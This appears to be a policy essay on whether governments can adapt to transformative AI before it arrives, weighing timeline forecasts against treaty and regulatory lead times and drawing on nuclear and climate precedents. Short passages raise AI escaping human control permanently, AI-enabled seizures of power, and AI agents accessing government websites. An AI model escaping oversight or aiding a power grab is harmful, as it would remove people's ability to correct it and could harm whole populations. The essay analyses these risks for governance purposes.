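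Because private companies own the AI models, Trump's officials have to ask for one under that order, whereas Truman could tell the Army to hand over its bombs. The thirty days that officials may keep a model came out of a negotiation. Chesterman makes the broader point that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments still control the markets, land and electricity that the companies depend on, so they could take more control than they have. The American government has the legal tools to do so but has chosen voluntary schemes.

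Fear of China speeds up measures that add to American strength, as fear of the Soviet Union did. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, still one of its strictest measures on AI. The June 2026 order is mostly about defending American computers, and Budd defended the NIST centre partly because it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models. The same fear gives Washington a reason to reject limits on its own companies, just as the Senate in 1997 rejected emissions limits that did not apply to China.

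The costs of regulating AI fall on very few companies. Belfield estimated in 2024 that rules on the most advanced models would need to cover only five to ten companies, and found that the supply chain for advanced AI is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each kind of equipment on the international nuclear control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. In this respect AI resembles ozone-destroying gases more than nuclear weapons or coal. DuPont, which made those gases, came to support restricting them, but it had other products to sell. AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to Kornbluh, so a similar change of sides is much less likely.

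Chesterman observes that AI companies increasingly accept the need for some rules in theory but resist specific ones in practice. That fits the cut from 90 days to 30, although nobody outside the White House can say how much the lobbying contributed. Governments face pressure from the other side too. Rugaber and colleagues mention opposition among voters of both parties to the data centres that AI companies are building. Data centres are a local and visible grievance, which climate campaigners seldom had against carbon dioxide.

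So far, the pace has been closest to that of climate policy in the 1990s. Governments quickly founded bodies to study the problem, signed declarations that set no limits, and put off the rules that would cost companies most. The response to AI is less like the response to the bomb after 1945, because no Western government has taken control of AI as Congress took control of atomic energy within a year.

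Governments imposed binding rules on AI companies earlier than either precedent would suggest, and also began to undo them earlier. The EU postponed its main AI deadline before it arrived, whereas its climate reporting law at least took effect for the largest companies before the EU changed it. In the United States, an order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report large training runs to the government, and in September 2024 Belfield described this as settled policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

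## Time needed and time available

Whether governments are moving too slowly on AI depends on how long they have. Suppose a government decides in year S to begin an adaptation with a lead time of L years. The adaptation will be working in time if transformative AI arrives later than year S + L, so

chance of finishing first = 1 − F(S + L)

where F(t) is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of arrival by the start of 2031, a four-year adaptation begun at the start of 2027 has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first. Starting a year late does as much damage as taking a year longer.

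The time available (F) has to come from forecasters, who disagree by decades. We have to estimate the time needed (L) from past adaptations, and the estimate depends on which event we choose as the start.

### Forecasts from the first half of 2026

In early 2026 Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, estimated in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* when there will be AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median year is 2038. He gives a 10 per cent chance that such AI arrives within three years, about 20 per cent within five, and 10 per cent that it takes more than a century. Ord thinks everyone should consider a roughly similar range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much that nobody can be confident the others are wrong.

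Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects powerful AI much sooner. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Ord broke the forecast down by US presidential term. It gave a 28 per cent chance of this happening in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after, and 24 per cent later. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he gave a one in ten chance that it was more than 25 years away.

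Larger groups have given later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

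Ord and the surveyed experts were forecasting different things, which explains part of the gap between 2038 and 2050. The institute's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could change the world a great deal before any system met that definition. On a survey question closer to Ord's, experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be on the scale of agriculture or greater. Ord gives 50 per cent by 2038, so the two estimates are not so far apart.

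The panel's forecasts may also be slightly too slow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete with 80 per cent success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

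### The pace of progress in late 2026

Forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a set of well-known forecasters and finds that only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a forecast moved to an earlier date, including Kokotajlo. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. The same month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

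The biggest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. After eleven weeks there, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

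Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports on a single score that Anthropic compiles from many tests. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

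There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which real work seldom has. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. However, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

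Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Kokotajlo, revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

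These forecasts depend heavily on one partly redacted study of one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4 per cent. Either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and they suspect the model was wrong. Some of their simpler methods give later dates, including one that extrapolates from what AI company staff say about their own productivity and puts the superhuman researcher in mid-2028.

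The forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI on purpose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same group's August instalment, gives dates that apply if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. But some adaptations would do so. A treaty that capped the computing power used for training would add to the time available as soon as companies obeyed it, and even the prospect of one might. Companies could also slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September, while METR was finding that his company had sped up.

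### How long a treaty takes

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on a pact that set rules for the largest AI training runs and let each side verify the other's compliance. He collected average negotiating times for five classes of past agreement and weighted each class by how much he thought it resembled such a pact.

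| Class of agreement | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties between Washington and Moscow on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Inspection agreements that richer countries made with the IAEA under the NPT | 20% | 9.4 |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |
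| Weighted average | | 4.5 |

The inspection agreements raise the average, which would be 3.3 years without them. Guest settled on four years, with a range of two to eight, because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than the diplomats in his sample.

He starts counting at different points for different classes. For the treaties between Washington and Moscow, he counts from the start of formal talks, which leaves out the years when one side refused to hold them. The four nuclear agreements of 1956 to 1972 took an average of about seven and a half years from the first serious proposal to signature. Some of his classes also overlap, and the broadest includes many agreements between friendly countries on minor subjects, which makes it weak evidence about rivals.

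Guest counts his four years from what he calls a "risk awareness moment", when alarm about extreme risks from AI is so widespread that extreme measures become possible. This is a later starting point than a proposal. He thought the alarm would have to spread among policy elites, and probably the public too, in at least one of the two countries. Even then, he gave only about a 40 per cent chance that the two would negotiate seriously enough to succeed, given time. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what to ask for by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. He also expected little delay after signature, which is optimistic compared with the Kyoto Protocol, which waited seven years for ratification.

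His clock has probably not started. Americans dislike AI more than they fear it. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites polls in which 26 per cent of voters feel positive about AI and 46 per cent negative, but notes that AI is not on Gallup's list of the problems Americans consider most important. McGuire expects AI to be the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. Some politicians are already alarmed. Kornbluh describes a proposal by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI systems from improving themselves, and another by Senator Mark Kelly to give federal agencies six months to write safety standards. But opening negotiations with Beijing is up to the president, who has said he opposes controls.

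### The numbers

The table gives the chance, in per cent, that an adaptation begun in January 2027 finishes before transformative AI arrives.

| Lead time | Ready in January | Ord | Ord, at twice the pace | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Guest's AI treaty) | 2031 | 80 | 63 | 55 | 92 |
| 5 years (the shorthand for the bomb) | 2032 | 76 | 54 | 46 | 91 |
| 8 years (nuclear treaties, from first proposal) | 2035 | 63 | 48 | 31 | 86 |
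| 30 years (the shorthand for climate change) | 2057 | 41 | 28 | Under 10 | 51 |

Each column depends on how probability is spread between the few dates the forecasters gave. Ord gave 10 per cent by the start of 2029, 20 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2038 and 90 per cent by 2126. If probability accumulates at an even rate between those dates, it reaches 24 per cent by January 2032, which leaves a 76 per cent chance that a five-year adaptation finishes in time. Assuming an even rate favours the slowest adaptations, because the probability in real forecasts tapers off gradually after its peak instead of staying flat for ninety years. If it tapers steadily after 2038, Ord's 41 per cent falls to about 32.

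The rule spreads each of Kokotajlo's shares evenly over its presidential term. January 2031 falls halfway through the next term, so the probability by then is 28 plus half of 35, or 45.5 per cent, which leaves 55 per cent after rounding. That is slightly too high for a four-year adaptation, because even spreading puts his median in mid-2031 and he gave 2030. The true figure is 50 per cent or a little below. The bottom row can be no higher than 10 per cent, because he gave a one in ten chance of a wait longer than 25 years.

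The figures in the panel's column are the institute's probabilities for each date, which assume the milestone comes this century, multiplied by the 80 per cent chance that it does. The column's early figures are the least reliable in the table because they assume that the probability rises evenly until 2039 and use the stricter definition.

The column "Ord, at twice the pace" roughly corrects for METR's finding by counting each year from January 2027 as two years of the progress Ord had in mind. A four-year adaptation therefore uses up eight of those years. The column is too pessimistic, because Ord's spread must already have allowed for some acceleration, but it shows how much depends on whether the measured speed-up lasts.

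None of the figures are adjusted for transformative AI not having arrived in 2026. The adjustment would raise Ord's 80 to about 83 and Kokotajlo's 55 to about 61. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, and this outweighs the adjustment by a wide margin, so omitting it does not make the table too pessimistic. On the November forecasts, an adaptation that takes one year has only a 35 to 65 per cent chance of finishing before AI can do all white-collar work.

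The table also treats lead times as exactly known. Over Guest's range of two to eight years, the chance of finishing before transformative AI falls from 90 to 63 per cent on Ord's spread, and from 72 to 31 per cent on Kokotajlo's. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee a treaty. If alarm began in January 2027 and Guest's 40 per cent holds, the chance of a signed agreement before transformative AI is about 32 per cent on Ord's spread and 22 per cent on Kokotajlo's. Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that serious negotiation is no likelier when AI is moving fast, which may be wrong, since fast progress would help to frighten governments.

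If the alarm comes with the 2028 election, as McGuire's prediction suggests, and negotiators start in January 2029, a treaty that takes four years would be ready in January 2033. This two-year delay lowers its chance of being in time from 80 to 71 per cent under Ord's forecast and from 55 to 37 per cent under Kokotajlo's. The drop is twice as large for Kokotajlo because he puts the largest share of his probability in the 2029–2033 presidential term.

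### Which event institutions have to beat

All of this treats transformative AI as a single event. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, even if the underlying methods keep improving quickly.

They separate the invention of better methods from three later stages. Companies have to turn a method into reliable products, people have to start using them, and finally organisations have to rearrange their work around them. This last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners had access to electric power from the 1880s, but it did little for productivity for nearly forty years. At first they swapped one big steam engine for one big electric motor. The gains came once they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, with a new layout and differently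 trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, and expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite, for example, a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when a hospital used it. They also think headline adoption figures are misleading. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

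Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October Ars Technica report on research that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap: AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Programming is the work AI does best, and programmers adopted it early, so the gap will probably be wider in other professions. The Ledger also notes a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections.

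But companies and armies have also taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity. The August instalment of the AI Futures forecasts estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. Revenue measures what customers pay, though, and a firm can pay for a tool long before changing how it works. McGuire cites the American commander in the Middle East, who said AI had cut some work in the Iran operations from hours or days to seconds. Armed forces normally take years to bring in new equipment.

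The argument that AI will spread slowly is weakest inside AI companies. A firm that uses its own model to build the next one doesn't have to persuade hospitals to adopt it or redesign a factory around it. In Anthropic's staff surveys, employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to four times within seven months. The forecasters who cite this think the staff probably exaggerate, and METR's twofold estimate, which measures results, is more convincing. Human review could become a bottleneck there too. If it doesn't, AI research could speed up greatly while most offices still use AI as they do now.

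So institutions face several deadlines. Rules on liability, hiring or company reporting have to be working by the time ordinary firms depend on AI, and on Narayanan and Kapoor's view there is more time for this. If the effects on society come twenty years after the capability, a thirty-year integration begun in January 2027 would be in time only if the capability arrived after January 2037. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, the chance of that is about 24 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent without the twenty-year delay. Four- and five-year adaptations would almost certainly be in time.

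A treaty limiting dangerous training runs does not have those twenty years, because it has to be in force before any company carries out such a run, whatever the rest of the economy is doing. There is even less time to prepare defences against AI-assisted hacking, because an attacker needs only one capable model and one badly protected network. Banks and power companies needed these defences in place by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

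## The argument that institutions will be too late

Short forecasts and long lead times combine into an argument that people who work on AI policy often rely on but seldom write out in full:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. The adaptations that matter take longer than that.
3. Adapting after it arrives is too late.
4. So institutions will not be ready unless governments prepare now or AI development slows down.

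Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters are the best-known defenders of the short timeline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces such expectations to the science fiction of the 1990s, when the novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a "Singularity" in which AI would rapidly become superintelligent. An idea's origin is weak evidence about whether it is true, and METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is harder to dismiss. Still, the premise is only that transformative AI *may* arrive soon, so the conclusion is also a matter of probability. The expert panel's forecast implies a 92 per cent chance that a four-year adaptation begun in January 2027 would be ready in time.

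People give two reasons for thinking that institutions adapt slowly. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* attributes this to slow procedure, as do writers on the pacing problem. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, blame politics. They think binding coordination on many aspects of AI is "close to impossible" at present because the United States has no reason to bind its own companies by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

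### A century of change in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They see a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, but they write mostly about the years just after it arrives. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because models get about ten times cheaper to run and companies have about two and a half times as much hardware. Once AI's effort matches that of human researchers, the total would start growing far faster than it ever has. They think a century of technological progress would probably follow in under ten years, with a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

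To show what this might do to governments, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. Governments set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

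The extra time mattered in the real crisis. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but after several days of argument he chose a naval blockade. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people did not. They compare this to living through a hundred years of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up together, the same events would just happen sooner.

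One reply is that governments could ask such capable AI to design the institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, including nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But a small group could use a less advanced AI to seize power before the better one exists. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and more intelligence might not shorten that by much. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has no reason to share. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

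They therefore claim only that if we wait, it will be too late to do certain things, such as prevent a seizure of power or agree how to share the gains. This is much easier to defend than the claim that it will be too late for everything.

### Whether adaptation has to be slow

The premise that adaptation takes longer than a few years is not true in every case. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission within a year of Hiroshima, and British ministers founded an AI institute eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The premise is much stronger for agreement between rivals and for integration, so the useful objections offer ways to speed up both.

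#### Crises

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis is the most likely route to binding international rules on AI, because leaders then have to decide quickly, the groups that normally block change lose some of their power, and doing nothing becomes worse than cooperating. They don't want a crisis, and call their approach "explicitly second-best".

Their best example, which they mention only briefly, is the response to the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine. A reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the Soviet Union and the United States both signed a convention that obliges governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. That was far quicker than any of the arms treaties. The negotiators could start from non-binding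 guidelines that the IAEA had published on the subject the year before. The convention also required little of governments, since it let each one decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994.

The same study describes two crises that changed international rules less. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally, because no international body had the job of dealing with such attacks. After COVID-19, which killed more than seven million people by the official count, governments took over five years to adopt a Pandemic Agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that its most important guidance is missing or non-binding. Governments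 had quarrelled over where the virus came from, and many people did not trust the experts.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, experts in the field already have authority, and an existing body can coordinate the response. An AI failure that froze banks in New York and Shanghai on the same day would meet most of these conditions. But if investigators traced a disaster to one country's model, governments would blame each other, as they did over COVID-19.

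The small shocks of 2026 have produced little institutional change. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC earlier in the year (Görgen 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). The same week, Trump and the companies signed their "morally binding" accord, which, Görgen points out, gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

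Waiting for a crisis also delays the start of negotiations, even though the crisis shortens the lead time. Suppose a treaty takes four years in ordinary conditions and one year after a disaster. If negotiators could begin in January 2027, waiting for a disaster would be quicker only if it happened before January 2030. If ordinary negotiation is impossible, as Wilkinson and colleagues believe, waiting adds no delay, but governments have no control over when they begin.

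#### Existing bodies with wider powers

Using an existing institution can save the time it takes to found a new one. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think the most realistic way to govern AI is to strengthen the weak, overlapping set of international institutions that already deal with it. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Financial Stability Board, which already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty.

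It has become harder for US agencies to apply old powers to new problems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes two years of Supreme Court decisions that restrict federal agencies. In 2024 the court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. It also now requires that Congress clearly authorise any rule on a question of broad public importance, and no American statute covers advanced AI in much detail. So an agency that used a general power in a new way would probably spend years in court, as the SEC did with its climate rule.

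On 29 June 2026 the court also allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. A president can now more easily get such agencies to act quickly on AI, or stop them from acting.

#### AI as a way to speed up government

AI might shorten the time institutions need to adapt as well as the time they have. Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, has made the most developed case that AI could speed up adaptation, and the economist James Broughel has responded to it.

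Caputo starts from what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and the public cannot easily follow what experts do. So the law makes agencies explain themselves at length, and this has become a burden. For example, the EPA took three years to make its latest change to one number, the limit on fine soot in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 public comments and write an introduction of about 200 pages.

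AI could sort the comments, put technical material into plain language and identify the assumptions behind a decision. Judges and members of Congress could use the same tools to question the agency. To oversee the AI, Caputo proposes that agencies document the purpose, testing and versions of every system they use, and go through a new public procedure when an update amounts to changing the rule. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. Caputo thinks agencies could build most of this with existing tools.

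Broughel replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that officials' incentives, rather than poor information, hold agencies back. Officials often decide first and write the justification afterwards, so with AI they would write better justifications for the same decisions.

Broughel thinks AI could also ruin public comment, a part of the rulemaking process that works. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A good comment used to take a lot of work, so officials could infer that its author had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Broughel argues that if anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with almost no effort, officials will stop trusting comments, and people with real knowledge will stop writing them. He compares this to the economist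 George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer low prices, and owners of good cars withdraw from the market. In 2017, before chatbots made fabrication easy, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on an American internet rule were fake.

Broughel's article appeared with a short reply from Caputo, who concedes that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. He thinks advanced AI might create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to monitor agencies directly.

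They are arguing mainly about whether government would become better. The climate record supports Broughel on whether it would become faster. Drafting and negotiation took only about half the time between the first treaty talks and the SEC's vote, and AI would do little for the other half. AI can shorten the reading and writing, but faster drafting will not make a senator who opposes a treaty vote for it sooner. Companies that want delay will also have AI to write their objections. Still, the soot limit suggests that AI could save a year or more on technical rules that few people oppose.

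Governments have also been slow to use AI well. The second Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tried to automate federal work in 2025. DOGE saved little money and had few successes with automation, according to *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025). *The AI Adoption Gap* blames a shortage of technical staff, convoluted purchasing rules, old computer systems and officials' fear of taking risks, and predicts that government will fall further behind private companies. Federal agencies are adopting AI, and reported more than 3,600 uses in their 2025 inventory, but that count doesn't show whether they made any decisions sooner.

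A government that used AI to speed itself up would bring other dangers. Caputo (2025) warned that officials who let AI systems make decisions about AI may be unable to understand those decisions, or to tell whether the systems serve their interests. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) fear that very advanced AI could make a state despotic, with far greater powers of surveillance, or cause it to lose legitimacy to private groups that use AI better.

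### Whether afterwards is too late

Nuclear weapons look like a counterexample to the claim that adapting after a technology arrives is too late. The United States used the bomb in August 1945, and governments later made nearly all the rules that restrain it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

Some of that was luck. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, is usually credited with talking him out of it. Kennedy later said the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Historians argue over both stories, and Kennedy's odds may be too high.

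The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years without a nuclear war, but it is unclear how much of that was luck. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would be 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be 21 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with institutions having made the bomb safe, but also with the world having run a dangerous risk every year and been lucky. Anyone who relies on the nuclear precedent for AI has to allow for the second possibility.

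The United States also had four years in which no other country had the bomb. Talks at the United Nations failed to produce an agreement in that time, but a mistake would have done less damage than it would later, because bombs and the aircraft to carry them were scarce. Even after 1949, the Soviet Union needed years to build a force that could reach American cities. Until coded locks and the direct link between Washington and Moscow arrived in the early 1960s, governments depended on small arsenals, caution and luck.

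For AI, the equivalent interval is the time between one developer gaining a dangerous capability and a rival, or anyone who wants it, gaining it too. The first measurable case suggests that this interval is short. OpenAI followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a similar model so soon that the White House responded to both together. Chinese companies have also narrowed the American lead by copying, and Kornbluh notes that they used tens of thousands of fake accounts to do it. The interval is plausibly several months, which is long enough for a president to issue an order but probably not for Congress to pass anything like the Atomic Energy Act.

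Scarcity will not help institutions much either. Each atomic bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years to make in quantity, whereas a company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies at once. Atomic bombs were also never sold to the public, but Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the head of an AI company can release a model publicly, after which the harm comes from whoever misuses it.

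The harm from adapting late depends on the danger. Banks and hospitals recovered from WannaCry and improved their defences afterwards, and they could probably do the same after most AI-assisted attacks. Unfair hiring software and unclear liability law could probably also be fixed late. If an AI system escaped human control for good, or a small group used one to take over a government, nobody would be able to adapt afterwards. An atomic bomb did nothing until a person decided to drop it, so the nuclear record offers little evidence about this kind of danger.

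### What could change the outcome

#### Plans written before a shock

A plan prepared in advance can shorten the lead time when an opportunity to act arises. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft whole treaties on AI now and decide later whether to adopt them. Negotiators would agree in advance on a core made up of the main duties, the vocabulary and an outline of how to check compliance. They would write the rest as separate modules to fit whatever crisis occurs, and leave enforcement to existing bodies where possible.

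They cite as a model the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases that replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate strongly. American diplomats led the drafting of a full text years before other governments were willing to agree. This example supports drafting early but not waiting for a crisis, since no crisis came before the signing.

How much a plan helps depends on when transformative AI is expected. If a negotiation begins in January 2027 and a draft shortens it from four years to three, the chance of finishing before transformative AI rises by about five percentage points on Ord's forecast and nearly nine on Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast. The gain is modest, but a small team of lawyers and engineers can write a draft for far less than a government spends on a testing institute.

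However, a plan made in advance may address the wrong problem. AI rules based on the computing power used in training were already becoming outdated within two years, and anyone drafting a treaty in 2027 would have to guess what a crisis in 2030 will be about. Modules help only if somebody keeps rewriting them. Plans also favour whoever had the time and money to write them. After the 2008 crash, rich countries dominated the bodies that wrote the new banking rules, and poorer countries had to live with the result. Most of the technical knowledge needed for an AI treaty sits inside the companies it would restrict. Even a careful plan fails if governments want different things, as happened with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

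#### Rules that wait for a danger sign

Governments could also agree today on rules that take effect only when something specific happens. Companies and states accept such rules more easily because the rules would bind them only later, if at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the point when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers as the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. They fear that without an agreed threshold, each small advance will look unremarkable and nobody will ever declare an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that take effect under stated conditions and are subject to court review. These could include the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system's use.

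Banking already has a rule like this. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and those that score above a threshold must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision.

Measuring AI is much harder than measuring a bank. Nobody outside the leading companies can say what share of their research AI does, and even METR's long visit to Anthropic produced only a rough estimate. A company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to count in its own favour. Outside auditors with a legal right to the data would reduce that problem, but no US federal law provides for them.

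Governments also tend to relax thresholds when complying with them becomes burdensome. Congress raised the threshold for the strictest bank supervision within eight years of setting it, and the EU postponed its main AI deadline. A rule triggered by a danger sign would take effect when the leading company and its government had the most to lose by obeying it, so it would need to be hard to repeal. But that would also make a badly chosen threshold hard to correct.

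#### Faster lawmaking

Kornbluh, who thinks the window to control AI is closing, wants Congress to write duties and deadlines into law, along with default rules that apply if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this in 1984, when it banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste starting on a series of fixed dates unless the EPA had first set treatment standards. The default gave companies a reason to want the standards finished, because without standards they could not bury the waste. The EPA issued the last large group of standards in May 1990, when the final ban was due.

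The same device could work for AI if the default were strict enough, such as a ban on releasing any model above some level of capability until the agency has published its tests. Companies that now gain from delay would then benefit if the agency moved quickly, but they would also press for tests that were quick and easy to pass. The waste rules took five and a half years even under the threat of the default, though the agency that wrote them had far more resources than the American testing centre has. Kornbluh points out that the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs, more than a hundred times the centre's budget.

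Haste can also produce bad law that lasts, as when a spy scandal led senators to tighten the secrecy rules on the bomb in 1946. The Centre for Future Generations thinks AI rules come too slowly, but it also worries that the EU's AI Act may have come too early and committed European institutions to an approach that doesn't match how AI develops and will be hard to change.

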